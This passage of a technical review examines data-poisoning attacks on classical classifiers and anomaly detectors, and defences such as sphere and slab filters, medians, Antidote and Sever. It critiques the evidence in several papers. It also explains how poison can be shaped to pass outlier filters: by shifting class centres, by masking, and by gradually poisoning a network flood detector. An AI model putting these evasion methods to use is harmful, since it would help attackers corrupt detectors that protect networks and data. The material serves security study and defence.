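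That ranking depends heavily on the results at 15% poisoning. At 25%, the supposedly resilient tree lost nearly as much accuracy on Iris as naive Bayes did. Naive Bayes's accuracy rose from about 37% at 15% poisoning, little better than guessing among three species, to 56% at 25%.

The accuracy losses on Iris correspond, within rounding, to whole numbers of flowers out of 57. At 15% poisoning, nearest neighbours classified 13 fewer flowers correctly and the decision tree 7 fewer, so six flowers separate one of the "most affected" models from the most resilient one. Paracha and colleagues don't report how much the results vary over repeated random splits, and a different split could easily reorder models this close together. Only the collapse of naive Bayes is too large for a few flowers to explain.

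### Why model types react differently

Gaussian naive Bayes summarises each class by the mean and variance of each feature. It picks the class whose bell curves best fit the input, after weighting each class by its share of the training data. Every relabelled example changes these estimates, and a distant one changes the variance in proportion to its squared distance from the class mean.

The earlier example with one feature and two classes, centred at −2 and +2, shows how these wrong labels can affect a classifier. Suppose the attacker relabels 30 of the 200 examples, either the 15 farthest from the boundary in each class or the 30 farthest in the right-hand class alone. The last row of the table shows an idealised local learner, which gives each input the most common label around it. It approximates both nearest neighbours and a fully grown tree.

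| Classifier | Error before | 15 relabelled in each class | 30 relabelled in the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class centre | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 2.3% | 2.3% | 14.6% |
| Idealised local learner | 2.3% | 17% | 17% |

In the one-sided case, the relabelled points widen the left class's bell curve from a standard deviation of 1 to 2.4. The right class loses its far tail, so its curve narrows to 0.7. The wide curve is higher than the narrow one below 0.63 and above 2.83, so inputs above 2.83, which belong most clearly to the right class, get the left label. When the attacker relabels both sides equally, the two curves change in the same way and the boundary stays at 0. Naive Bayes is therefore fragile when the wrong labels are split unevenly between the classes, which is likely in data like Iris, where one class stands apart.

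Paracha and colleagues say instead that the attack caused the collapse by upsetting the class probabilities. The probabilities they report match each class's share of the training data. One Iris class fell from 35% to 25% when they relabelled 10% of the flowers, but it was back at 33% when they relabelled 15% and the model collapsed. The distorted means and variances are the more likely cause.

A nearest-neighbours classifier labels a point by a vote among the training points closest to it, and its resistance to poisoning depends on how many of them vote. In a separate test on Iris, a classifier with three neighbours lost 15.8 points under the heaviest poisoning, while one with fifteen lost only 2.8. Two wrong labels are enough to decide a vote among three neighbours but rarely decide one among fifteen. Extra neighbours help less when the wrong labels are close together, as in the worked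 example, because the wrong labels are then the majority throughout their region.

A decision tree can isolate a few wrongly labelled examples with extra splits and leave the rest of its structure unchanged. On Iris, the importance score of the tree's main feature fell only from 0.90 to 0.79 at 15%, which suggests that the main split survived. The damage is then limited to inputs that fall in the isolated regions. If the wrong labels fill a whole region, the tree should misclassify roughly the share of inputs that fall there, and its loss of 12.28 points at 15% is about that size.

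A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data, so some trees are trained without a given wrong label. Paracha and colleagues attribute the forest's robustness to averaging across the trees. But their listed configuration has only three trees, and at 15% poisoning the forest misclassified three more Iris flowers than the single tree did.

The SVM's resistance is surprising because, under hinge loss, relabelling the points deepest inside a class should pull the boundary most strongly. It may have held up because the effects of wrong labels in different classes partly cancel, and because its curved boundary can bend around some of those points. Paracha and colleagues attribute the resistance to a nearly unchanged margin, but their margin scores for Iris go from 0.005 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, and the score for ISIC drops by 70%.

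The perceptron failed on Iris at 15% poisoning, but the effects at the other levels were much smaller. This looks more like unstable training on about a hundred flowers than a steady response to poison.

### Problems with the evidence

It is unclear whether the test labels stayed clean. Paracha and colleagues write that they tested on a clean 25% of the data, but their published algorithm changes the labels before splitting the data. If the code followed the algorithm, about 15% of the test labels were wrong at the 15% poisoning level. A model unaffected by the poison would then appear to lose up to 15 points of accuracy, while a model that had learned the wrong labels would be marked correct for repeating them. This could reverse the ranking.

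The nearest-neighbour results also conflict. The main result for Iris at 15% is an accuracy loss of 22.81 points, but the test of different numbers of neighbours gives a loss of 5.4 points with five neighbours, the number in the listed configuration. Accuracies in that test are mostly multiples of 1/38, as expected with 38 test flowers, so the two results seem to come from different splits of the data.

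The MNIST figures from the same test have a more serious problem. Twelve of the sixteen reappear, identical to the second decimal, in Paracha's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*. The thesis presents them as results for random label flips on CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic. Different attacks on unrelated datasets would not produce the same twelve numbers, so at least one table is wrong.

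The 2024 paper has no random-flipping baseline, so it can't show that relabelling the farthest points does more harm than relabelling the same number at random. It leaves comparison with other attacks out of its scope and doesn't test a filter, though its suggestions for future work include removing outliers before training.

### Number of classes and imbalance

Paracha and colleagues conclude that having more classes weakens the attack, because accuracy fell steadily on MNIST but fluctuated on Iris and ISIC. A plausible explanation is that when the attacker spreads the new labels over nine wrong classes, no single wrong class gains many votes in any one place. But MNIST also has over a hundred times as many examples as either of the other datasets, so the effect of class count can't be separated from that of size using these three datasets. A fair test would use only MNIST and vary how many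 digits the classifier has to distinguish.

They also conclude, from ISIC alone, that class imbalance makes poisoning worse. About 76% of ISIC's examples belong to one class. Relabelling 15% of the data cut that share to 64% and raised the smallest class from 2% to 7%, so roughly 70% of the examples with that class's label were then wrong. Wrong labels can easily outnumber correct ones in a rare class. The overall losses fit the conclusion less well, since the decision tree lost 17.88 points on ISIC and 31.6 on Iris, which is balanced. Accuracy is also a poor measure for ISIC, because a classifier that always predicted the majority class would score about 76%.

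### The follow-up thesis

The thesis tests the same model types (with a simpler perceptron) against random label flips, on four two-class datasets of network traffic and botnets. Decision trees, which Paracha and colleagues had called resilient, came out worst this time, losing 14.42 points on average at 25%, while random forests held up best. Paracha describes naive Bayes and the SVM as only slightly affected in most cases, though both lost about 35 points on one dataset. These two models have identical values in the tables of attack success for all four datasets, so the result for at least one of them is doubtful. The data, the number of classes and the attack all changed at once, so it is impossible to say which of them reversed the ranking.

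Paracha then applied the farthest-point attack to a skin-cancer classifier. Its makers had hardened it with adversarial training, in which a model also learns from slightly altered inputs meant to fool it. With 10% of labels changed, one table lists the SVM's accuracy as 36%, down from 74.5%, but another lists 36% as the SVM's error rate. The counts of misclassified images support the error rate. Among 151 test images, errors rose from 33 to 55 for the SVM, from 32 to 78 for the random forest and from 33 to 48 for the perceptron. Paracha names the SVM as the most affected, but the random forest did worst by these counts.

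By the same counts, the classifiers were poor at detecting cancer even before the attack. The clean SVM and perceptron missed all 24 malignant lesions in the test set, and the clean forest missed 20. Poisoning reduced the forest's misses to 13 but raised the number of benign images it misclassified from 5 to 63, out of 115. The count for the poisoned SVM can't be right, because it lists 25 misclassified malignant lesions and the test set has only 24.

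The losses were much smaller in a second application, where models help a 5G network and a Wi-Fi network share radio spectrum. With 20% of labels changed, the SVM lost 6.6 points and the perceptron lost 2.9.

The thesis also proposes a defence, SecureLearn, which needs no trusted data. It replaces an example's label if another label has at least 40% of the votes among the example's seven nearest neighbours. It then discards examples more than three standard deviations from the mean and adds slightly altered copies of examples near the boundary. The vote works for scattered wrong labels but fails if the attacker has relabelled a whole neighbourhood, because the neighbours then have the same wrong label.

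On the small Iris set, SecureLearn detected at least 83% of the labels changed by the farthest-point attack. On MNIST, it detected 50% to 67% of the changed labels for decision trees, 56% to 66% for random forests and about 99% for naive Bayes. Yet the naive Bayes model's recall, the share of each class's examples that it recognised, stayed near 57%, and naive Bayes probably models raw pixels poorly even without poisoning.

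Paracha compared SecureLearn with two older defences. One comes from Paudice and colleagues, though the thesis cites both their outlier filter and a separate relabelling method as the source for this defence. The other rejects examples that make the classifier worse. The table shows recall on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed.

| Model and defence | Farthest points relabelled | Random points relabelled |
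|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Paudice and colleagues | 82.19% | 81.96% |
| Random forest, SecureLearn | 84.19% | 83.40% |
| Decision tree, Paudice and colleagues | 78.09% | 78.28% |
| Decision tree, SecureLearn | 78.20% | 77.44% |

SecureLearn's lead is at most two points here, and for the decision tree it disappears under random flips. The table omits the second older defence because the thesis prints almost exactly the same recall for it on Iris as on MNIST, for three types of model. The comparison between columns matters more than the one between rows, and it shows that the farthest-point attack and random flipping differ by less than one point on the same data. Choosing the farthest points therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage over random flipping, at least with these defences in place.

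### The fewest labels that flip one prediction

Distance from the boundary is only a shortcut for finding damaging labels, and there is probably no efficient exact method, even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who wants one particular input to receive a chosen class. They asked for the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives that input the chosen class. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the size of the data.

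The proof turns a known hard problem into training data. The problem is to find the fewest dots that together touch every line in a network of dots joined by lines. Each dot becomes a negative example with one feature of its own. Each line becomes a positive example with the features of its two dots, plus an extra feature shared by all lines. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be classified as negative, so the extra feature's weight must be negative. A line example can then stay positive only if at least one of its dots has a positive weight, which requires changing that dot's label. Relabelling the line instead never reduces the number of changes, so the minimum number of label changes equals the minimum number of dots needed to touch every line.

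This argument works only if the classifier's offset b is zero. If b can take any value, setting every weight to 1 and b to −2 satisfies all the conditions without changing any label. The problem is still hard, because solving it for both possible labels of one target and keeping the smaller answer would give the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes. Finding that classifier is known to be NP-hard.

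Gupta and colleagues therefore computed bounds on the number. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solved each part exactly and added up the results. For the upper bound, they added enough copies of the target, with the label the attacker wants, to force the classifier to give it that label, and then counted the original examples that the classifier got wrong. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training examples (for telling handwritten 0s from 4s) to about 31% (for loan applications). The true number could be far lower than the upper bound. For census records, the lower bound averaged 87 examples out of 80,136, and the upper bound averaged 2,542.

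These counts include examples that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack, because the definition requires a perfect fit to the altered labels. A high count can therefore mean that the data are noisy rather than safe.

In the most striking case Gupta and colleagues found, changing two training labels was enough for a linear model to classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. This shows that such a model exists, but ordinary training may not find it. When they relabelled the examples behind the upper bound and retrained, the new model assigned the target to the chosen class only 17% of the time on the digits, but nearly always on a set of tweets.

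## Filtering by distance from the class centre, and poison that moves the centre

The filters that Paudice and colleagues tested compare each new example with trusted ones. A defender who has no trusted data can instead compare each example with the average of its class and discard it if it is too far away. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated how much damage an attacker can do to an SVM protected by such a filter. The amount of damage changes sharply once the attacker can influence the average.

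### The sphere and the slab

Steinhardt and colleagues combine two filters. The sphere filter limits an example's distance from its class centre in any direction. It keeps an example x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, where c is the centre of the class x is labelled as and r is a threshold. The slab filter limits only the distance along the line joining the two class centres. It keeps x if |(x − c)·(c − c′)| ≤ s, where c′ is the centre of the other class and s is a threshold. The left side equals the distance from c to x along that line, multiplied by the distance between the centres. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the filters with thresholds that discard about 30% of the genuine examples.

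Each filter removes some poison that the other misses. Suppose there are 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class centres are 4 apart. Genuine examples lie about 10 from their centre, because small deviations in many features add up, so a sphere that keeps most of them needs a radius of about 10. An attacker can therefore move an example 10 towards the other class's centre, which puts it 6 beyond that centre. The slab rules this out, because genuine examples vary by only about 1 along the line between the centres. But the slab sets no limit in the other 99 directions, where only the sphere constrains the attacker.

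### A cap on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore derived a cap on the damage any attack can do, given a dataset and filter. Let n be the number of clean examples and ε the poisoning rate, so the attacker adds εn examples. The feasible set F contains every labelled example that would pass the filter. The derivation has four steps.

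1. The average loss on the clean training data stands in for the loss on new inputs.
2. Loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the surviving poison can only increase the total. The clean loss is therefore at most the combined loss on clean and poisoned examples, divided by n.
3. The defender's model minimises this combined loss, so its combined loss is no higher than that of any other model θ.
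4. For a fixed θ, the attacker raises the combined loss most by placing all εn examples at the one feasible position where θ has its highest loss.

Together these give a cap, where L(θ) is the average loss of θ on the clean data and ℓ(θ; x, y) is its loss on one example:

worst-case loss ≤ min over θ of [ L(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the same number also caps the error rate.

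The cap depends on two assumptions. Step 1 assumes that the training set is large enough, and the model constrained enough, for training loss and test loss to be close. Step 3 assumes that the genuine examples the filter discards would have made little difference to the model. The second assumption is somewhat less plausible when a filter discards 30% of the genuine examples.

The earlier example with one feature and classes centred at −2 and +2 shows how the cap depends on the threshold. With only one direction, the sphere and the slab are the same filter. The table gives the cap for a linear classifier with hinge loss and no limit on its weights.

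| Filter keeps examples within | Genuine examples discarded | Cap on error, 3% poison | Cap on error, 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of their class centre | 32% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 of their class centre | 4.6% | 8.8% | 36% |
| 3 of their class centre | 0.3% | 14% | 63% |

With the tightest filter, every example that passes is well on its own side of the boundary, so one model can have zero loss on every possible poisoned example. At a threshold of 2, the feasible set reaches the midpoint between the classes. An attacker can place an example with either label there, and every model has a loss of at least 1 for one of the two labels. At a threshold of 3, the poison can lie inside the other class, and at 30% the cap no longer guarantees anything useful. The caps all exceed the true clean error of 2.3%, partly because hinge loss also penalises correctly classified examples close to the boundary.

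For real data, Steinhardt and colleagues find the cap by repeatedly finding the feasible example on which the current model has the highest loss, then adjusting the model to reduce its loss on that example and on the clean data. These examples form a candidate attack. The damage from training on them is a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and the cap is an upper bound. When the loss is convex, meaning that its only local minimum is the lowest one, the two bounds converge as the dataset grows.

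### Results when the defender has the true centres

In the first set of experiments, the filter used the true class centres, which the attacker could not change. Two of the datasets consisted of images. One had 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and the other, Dogfish, had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. A neural network had reduced each Dogfish photograph to 2,048 features. Even with 30% poison, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. The certified caps were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish.

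The candidate attack placed most of its examples very close together at the edge of the feasible set. It did more damage than flipping labels or using Biggio and colleagues' method of moving points step by step. Yet the SVM could fit nearly all the poison while misclassifying few genuine images, because the filter had confined the poison to places where it hardly conflicted with the clean data.

IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled by sentiment, was much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%, although the filter again had the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the 89,527 word features, most of which have little to do with sentiment. Each irrelevant word gives genuine reviews another way to differ from their class centre, so the sphere has to be larger to include them, but the class centres are no farther apart.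 The feasible set therefore extends well into the other class, as it does at a threshold of 3 in the table.

The true worst case for IMDB could be higher than 23%. Reviews contain whole numbers of words, and the software couldn't find the worst feasible example under that restriction, so the search rounded its answers. This left a wide gap between the damage the search achieved and the cap.

### When the poison helps to set the centre

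A defender normally has to compute the centres from the available data, including the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with centres computed this way.

| Dataset | Error, no poison | Error, 30% poison, true centres | Error, 30% poison, poisoned centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

The MNIST figure is close to what random guessing would give. The attack worked mainly by rotating the slab. The slab's direction depends on both class centres, so poison that moves one centre sideways rotates the line along which the filter measures distance.

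In the example with 100 features, let the classes have 100 examples each, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in the first two features and at 0 in the rest. An attacker adds 60 examples with the left label at (3.33, 5.33), a poisoning rate of 30%. They lie 5.33 from the true left centre along the line joining the two centres, so a slab based on the true centres that allows a distance of about 1 would reject them all. But the poison moves the left centre to (0, 2). The joining line now runs diagonally from (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the poison lies at right angles to it from the new centre, so its distance along the line is zero. Its full distance from the new centre is 4.7, well within a sphere of radius 10. The centre of the genuine left-class examples is also at distance zero along the new line, so the rotation does not make the class as a whole look suspicious.

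An attacker who adds 10 examples (a poisoning rate of 5%) instead of 60 cannot turn the slab as easily, because each example has to lie much farther out to move the centre enough. To get as far along the original line and still pass the rotated slab, the examples would have to lie more than 12 from the poisoned centre, and the sphere would reject them. This fits the MNIST results of Steinhardt and colleagues, in which the worst-case training loss stayed at or below 0.12 at poisoning rates up to 5%. The certificate therefore still holds at those rates, but it only limits the error to about 12%.

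The calculation is less exact with poisoned centres, because an example's position now affects which other examples pass the filter. The attacker now does better by splitting the poison among up to four positions than by placing it all at one, since some examples pull on the boundary while others only move the centres. Steinhardt and colleagues tried random splits among these positions and kept the most damaging result, so a more thorough search might find a stronger attack. They intend the method for judging a filter at the design stage. It needs the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have.

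### Masking and swamping

When a filter is fitted to data that contain outliers, the outliers can defeat it in two ways, which statisticians call masking and swamping. In masking, outliers hide one another by distorting the standard the filter measures them against. In swamping, they distort it so much that genuine examples look like outliers.

A common rule discards any example more than three standard deviations from the class mean. In the one-feature example, the left class has 100 examples centred at −2. If an attacker adds one poisoned example at 6, it lies 6.2 standard deviations from the new mean, and the rule removes it. Nine poisoned examples at 6 lie 3.03 standard deviations away, and the rule still removes them. Ten lie only 2.9 away, so the rule keeps them all. The additional examples pull the mean towards themselves and, more importantly, increase the standard deviation. Once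 a cluster makes up 10% of its class, it passes this rule however far out it lies. SecureLearn, from Paracha's thesis, includes the same rule.

A single poisoned example can cause swamping. Suppose the filter discards everything more than 3 from the class mean, which normally removes 0.3% of the genuine examples. The single example at 200, which moves the left class's mean to 0, makes the filter discard 16% of the class. The one at 604 makes it discard virtually the whole class. The filter also removes the poisoned example, but only after that example has shifted the mean. A defender can avoid this failure by removing the farthest example first and recomputing the mean before removing another. This doesn't prevent masking, because the first pass finds no outliers to remove.

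### Detectors that retrain on recent data

The sliding-window detector mentioned earlier works like a sphere filter, raising an alarm for any input farther than a radius r from the average. It retrains only on inputs it has accepted, so an attacker has to move the sphere a little at a time.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can move the centre. The attacker's best input always lies at the edge of the current sphere, in the direction of the target. The number of such inputs the attacker needs depends on how the detector treats old data. In the table, D is the distance the centre has to move, in radii, and n is the initial number of training examples.

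| Retraining policy | Attack inputs needed | D = 1, n = 1,000 | D = 3, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all data | at least n(e^D − 1) | about 1,700 | about 19,000 |
| Keep a window of fixed size n | nD | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the detector keeps everything, each new input counts for less than the one before, and the attacker's effort grows exponentially with distance. But such a detector also adapts slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of retraining. With a fixed window, the effort grows only in proportion to distance, and the same is true on average if the detector drops old examples at random. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that preserves variety by replacing the stored example nearest to each new one. The attack still advanced at a steady rate, and with many features it went faster than against an ordinary window.

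These figures assume the attacker supplies all the new data. If genuine inputs keep arriving, they pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new inputs. An average attack input pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, while an average genuine input pulls it back by D/n. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the centre can move no more than ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. That ratio is the number of attack inputs per genuine input, which is the poisoning rate as defined here. An attacker who adds 5 inputs for every 100 genuine ones can move the centre by at most 0.05 radii on average.

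Swamping weakens this cap. As the sphere moves, some genuine inputs fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from inputs that would pull the sphere back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector restore a saved state and stop retraining if its false alarm rate rises above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5% and an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

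They tested the theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 types of exploit, representing each request by the three-byte sequences in it. When the attacker had full control of the traffic and the window held 250 requests, every exploit eventually passed, and the attacker had to replace a number of requests equal to at most 35% of the window size. An attacker with limited control of the traffic needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of it, depending on the exploit. For one exploit, the theory predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

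The required shares are this low because the exploits started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. The cap on how far the centre can move therefore offers reassurance only when harmful inputs lie far from normal ones. The volume of genuine traffic gives a busy site some protection, but an attacker could fairly easily supply 15% of the requests to a quiet one.

### Poisoning a network monitor over several weeks

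Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a detector that learns directions instead of a centre. It monitors the links of a large computer network for sudden surges in traffic, such as those caused when someone floods a target in a denial-of-service attack. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the measurements vary most. It treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside them.

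To prepare for flooding a particular route, the attacker in this study adds fluctuating traffic to it during the training week. PCA treats the directions of greatest variance as normal, so the extra fluctuation turns one of them towards that route, much as poison turned the slab. The later flood then looks like ordinary variation. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the results for Abilene, an American research network with 144 routes and traffic readings every five minutes. The researchers poisoned one route at a time and simulated a flood on it at every reading of the following week.

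| Attacker | Added traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.67% |
| Sees one link | 10% | 28% |
| Sees all links and future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| Sees all links and future traffic | 30% | over 90% |

An attacker who sees all links and knows future traffic is unrealistic, and Rubinstein and colleagues included this case only to find the limits of the method. The attacker who sees a single link is more plausible and did nearly as well at 10%. An earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported that letting the detector learn more directions did not protect it.

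The detector retrains every week on the data it hasn't flagged. The attacker therefore has a reason to start small, since each week's poison only has to pass a detector that the previous week's poison has already loosened. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the Boiling Frog attack. When the traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week it missed more than 70%. On the slower schedules the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. On the 15% schedule it rejected much more at first, but within about a month the poison had distorted it too much for it to keep doing so.

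Reaching 50% in a single week took an increase of about 18%. Nelson contrasts this with the gradual attack's 5%, but 5% weekly growth adds up to about 16% after three weeks if it compounds. The gradual attack therefore seems to improve stealth more than it reduces the added traffic needed. The two figures also come from different data. The real traffic changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without poisoning, so the researchers ran the gradual attack on simulated traffic with a stable pattern.

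Ordinary faults can contaminate the same kind of detector. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues analysed a week of traffic from Abilene and a second backbone network and found PCA difficult to tune in practice. One problem was that routing outages could distort the detector's model of normal traffic.

### Estimating the centre despite the poison

If the centres are computed from trusted data, the poison can't move them. The best evidence of how much this helps is a comparison on MNIST, where the error behind the same filters was 4% with the true centres and 40% with centres computed from the poisoned data. This is an upper estimate of the benefit, because Steinhardt and colleagues did not test centres computed from a small trusted set. Such a set may still be enough for the slab, because the average of 100 trusted examples is typically off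 by only 0.1 standard deviations along the line joining the two centres, and the attacker can't choose the direction of the error.

A defender without trusted data can replace the mean with a median or with a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging the rest. The table shows both for the left class of the one-feature example, whose true centre is −2.

| Estimate of the centre | One poisoned example at 200 | 33 poisoned examples at 6 |
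|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −0.02 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | −1.98 | −0.31 |
| Mean after trimming 25% from each end | −1.99 | −1.46 |
| Median | −1.99 | −1.57 |

A trimmed mean works only if the share trimmed from each end is at least as large as the poison's share of the class, which is 25% in the last column. Trimming 10% from each end removes 13 of the 33 poisoned examples and 13 genuine ones, and the remaining 20 poisoned examples move the centre almost as far as before.

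The network study provides evidence for medians on real data. Rubinstein and colleagues built a second detector, Antidote, which centres the data on a multidimensional median, measures spread by the median distance from the median instead of the variance, and uses medians to set its alarm threshold. At any given level of poisoning, attackers evaded Antidote about half as often as the PCA detector. With 20% added traffic, the PCA detector did little better than chance at separating floods from normal traffic, while Antidote's performance barely changed. On clean data, Antidote was only slightly worse than the PCA detector.

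However, the attackers had designed their poison for PCA. The attack that relied on seeing all links was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against Antidote, which suggests it was poorly suited to that defence. An attack adapted to Antidote might do better.

Medians also lose their advantage when there are many features. Suppose a class has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that genuine examples lie about 100 from the centre. An attacker who controls 1% of the class places every poisoned example 1 standard deviation above the mean in every feature. These examples also lie 100 from the centre, so no sphere around the centre can separate them from the genuine ones. They move the mean by 0.01 in each feature, a total distance of 1, and the median by about 0.013 in each feature, a total distance of about 1.3.

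### Removing examples with outlying gradients

In the 10,000-feature case, no single poisoned example stands out, but the group does, because all its members lie in the same direction. The variance of the class along that direction is about 100, compared with 1 in any direction free of poison. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses this observation to build a filter, which it applies to the gradient of each example's loss rather than to its features. The gradient determines how the example changes the model during training. A small group of examples can move a model far only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which creates a direction with unusually high variance.

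Sever works in rounds:

1. Train the model in the usual way on all remaining examples.
2. Calculate each example's pull on the trained model and subtract the average pull.
3. Find the direction in which the pulls vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its pull along that direction, discard those with the highest scores, and start again.

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a guarantee for a version of Sever that discards examples partly at random. If the pulls of the genuine examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, then with a probability of at least 90%, the average pull on new data at the final model is at most of order σ√ε. An average pull of zero would mean that training had reached a minimum of the true loss. The guarantee does not weaken as the number of features d grows, whereas simple outlier removal tolerates a poisoning rate of only about 1/√d, or 1%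 for 10,000 features. But the guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For an SVM, the bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% poison before any constants. The main reason to use Sever is therefore its experimental results, which came from a simpler version that discards a fixed share of examples in each round.

The main test trained the SVM on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection, with 5,116 features. Its error was 3% without poison. Koh and colleagues had designed the attacks to get past several filters. With 1% poison, or about 41 emails, the worst attack raised the error to 7.3% for Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% for the other defences, which included discarding the examples farthest from their class mean, those with the largest loss and those with the largest gradients.

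At 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5% in the worst case. It never exceeded 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined, and the other six involved masking. Some poisoned emails were on the correct side of the trained boundary, where hinge loss gives them no influence on the boundary, so their scores did not reveal them. After Sever discarded other poisoned emails, the boundary shifted, leaving the hidden ones on the wrong side with high scores. The experiment had stopped after two rounds, and adding a third reduced the error on all six attacks to 7.4% or less.

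Swamping increased the error in a regression test on predicting the activity of drug compounds. The researchers placed the outliers so that the simpler filters gave them ordinary scores. Most of those filters did worse than no filter because they discarded mainly genuine examples. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

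These experiments gave the defender information that a real one would lack. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the true poisoning rate to decide how many examples to discard, and they used clean data to choose the penalty on large weights. The Enron attacks varied only the settings of an existing method, so none was designed from the start to defeat Sever. An attacker designing one would try to spread the pulls over many directions, so that no single direction had an unusual variance. The guarantee limits what this can achieve, but only if the genuine pulls have no dominant direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few dominant directions, and poison aligned with one would be harder to detect.

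## Poison designed to pass the filter

Most of the attacks that filters defeated were designed without the filter in mind. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and places its poison closer to the clean data than earlier attacks did so that the filter leaves it in the training set. How much damage the poison can still do depends on the type of filter and on how many examples the attacker can coordinate.

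### A penalty for looking unusual

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, first showed that Xiao and colleagues' attack on LASSO was conspicuous. Frederickson's team used the attack to make two poisoned examples for each of three datasets (Spambase, credit applications and the voting records of US representatives) and mixed each pair with 40 genuine examples. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried gave the poisoned pair the highest scores on every dataset.

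They trace the problem to the box that limits the attacker's search. Word counts have no natural maximum, so the attacker has to choose where the box ends. The poison does little harm if the box lies well inside the data, and is easy to detect if the box lies well outside it.

Frederickson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective. The attacker now looks for the point x that maximises

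W(x) − φ·Λ(x)

where W is the damage to the classifier, Λ measures how unusual the point looks, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about being caught. In the version they tested, Λ is zero as long as the point lies within a set distance of its nearest neighbour in the data, and infinite beyond that. The genuine data now determine the limit instead of an arbitrary box. With the distance set to 1, on features with a standard deviation of 1, the poisoned examples almost never had the highest score, and most scored much lower than before. That held even for detectors that work quite differently from the penalty, such as the local outlier factor.

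Frederickson and colleagues report only outlier scores for the real datasets. They measured accuracy on a toy dataset with two bell-shaped classes, adding one poisoned example to 50 genuine ones and averaging over 50 runs. The filter discarded any example whose distance to its nearest neighbour exceeded a threshold.

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.1% |
| One poisoned example, no filter | 87.8% |
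| One poisoned example, filter threshold 5 | 93.9% |
| One poisoned example, filter threshold 3 | 94.2% |
| One poisoned example, filter threshold 1 | 94.1% |

The filter prevented about three quarters of the damage, but a single example that passed it still lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The attacker has to know roughly where the threshold is, because the filter discards an example even slightly beyond it and the attack fails. An attacker who is unsure of the threshold has to stay well inside it.

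Frederickson and colleagues conclude that a very sensitive filter is better for the defender in this case. Their figures give little support for that, since the strictest threshold did no better than the middle one and only 0.2 points better than the loosest.

### What stealth costs, and what strictness costs

The running example, with one feature and a class-centre classifier, shows both sides of the trade-off. An attacker wants to move the boundary from 0 to 1, which would raise the average error to 8.0%. The filter discards left-labelled examples beyond a fixed distance from −2, the left class's centre, which the defender knows from trusted data. The last column shows the results when the genuine left class changes for reasons unrelated to an attack and its new members are centred at 0.

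| Filter keeps examples within | Poisoned examples needed | Genuine examples discarded | Genuine examples discarded after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 33 | practically none | practically none |
| 4 | 100 | under 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 2 | no number is enough | 4.6% | 50% |

A filter forces the attacker to use dozens or hundreds of plausible examples instead of one absurd example at 200. Whether this is practical depends on how the data are collected. A spammer may be able to create 200 accounts with almost no effort, but forging 200 medical records would be much harder.

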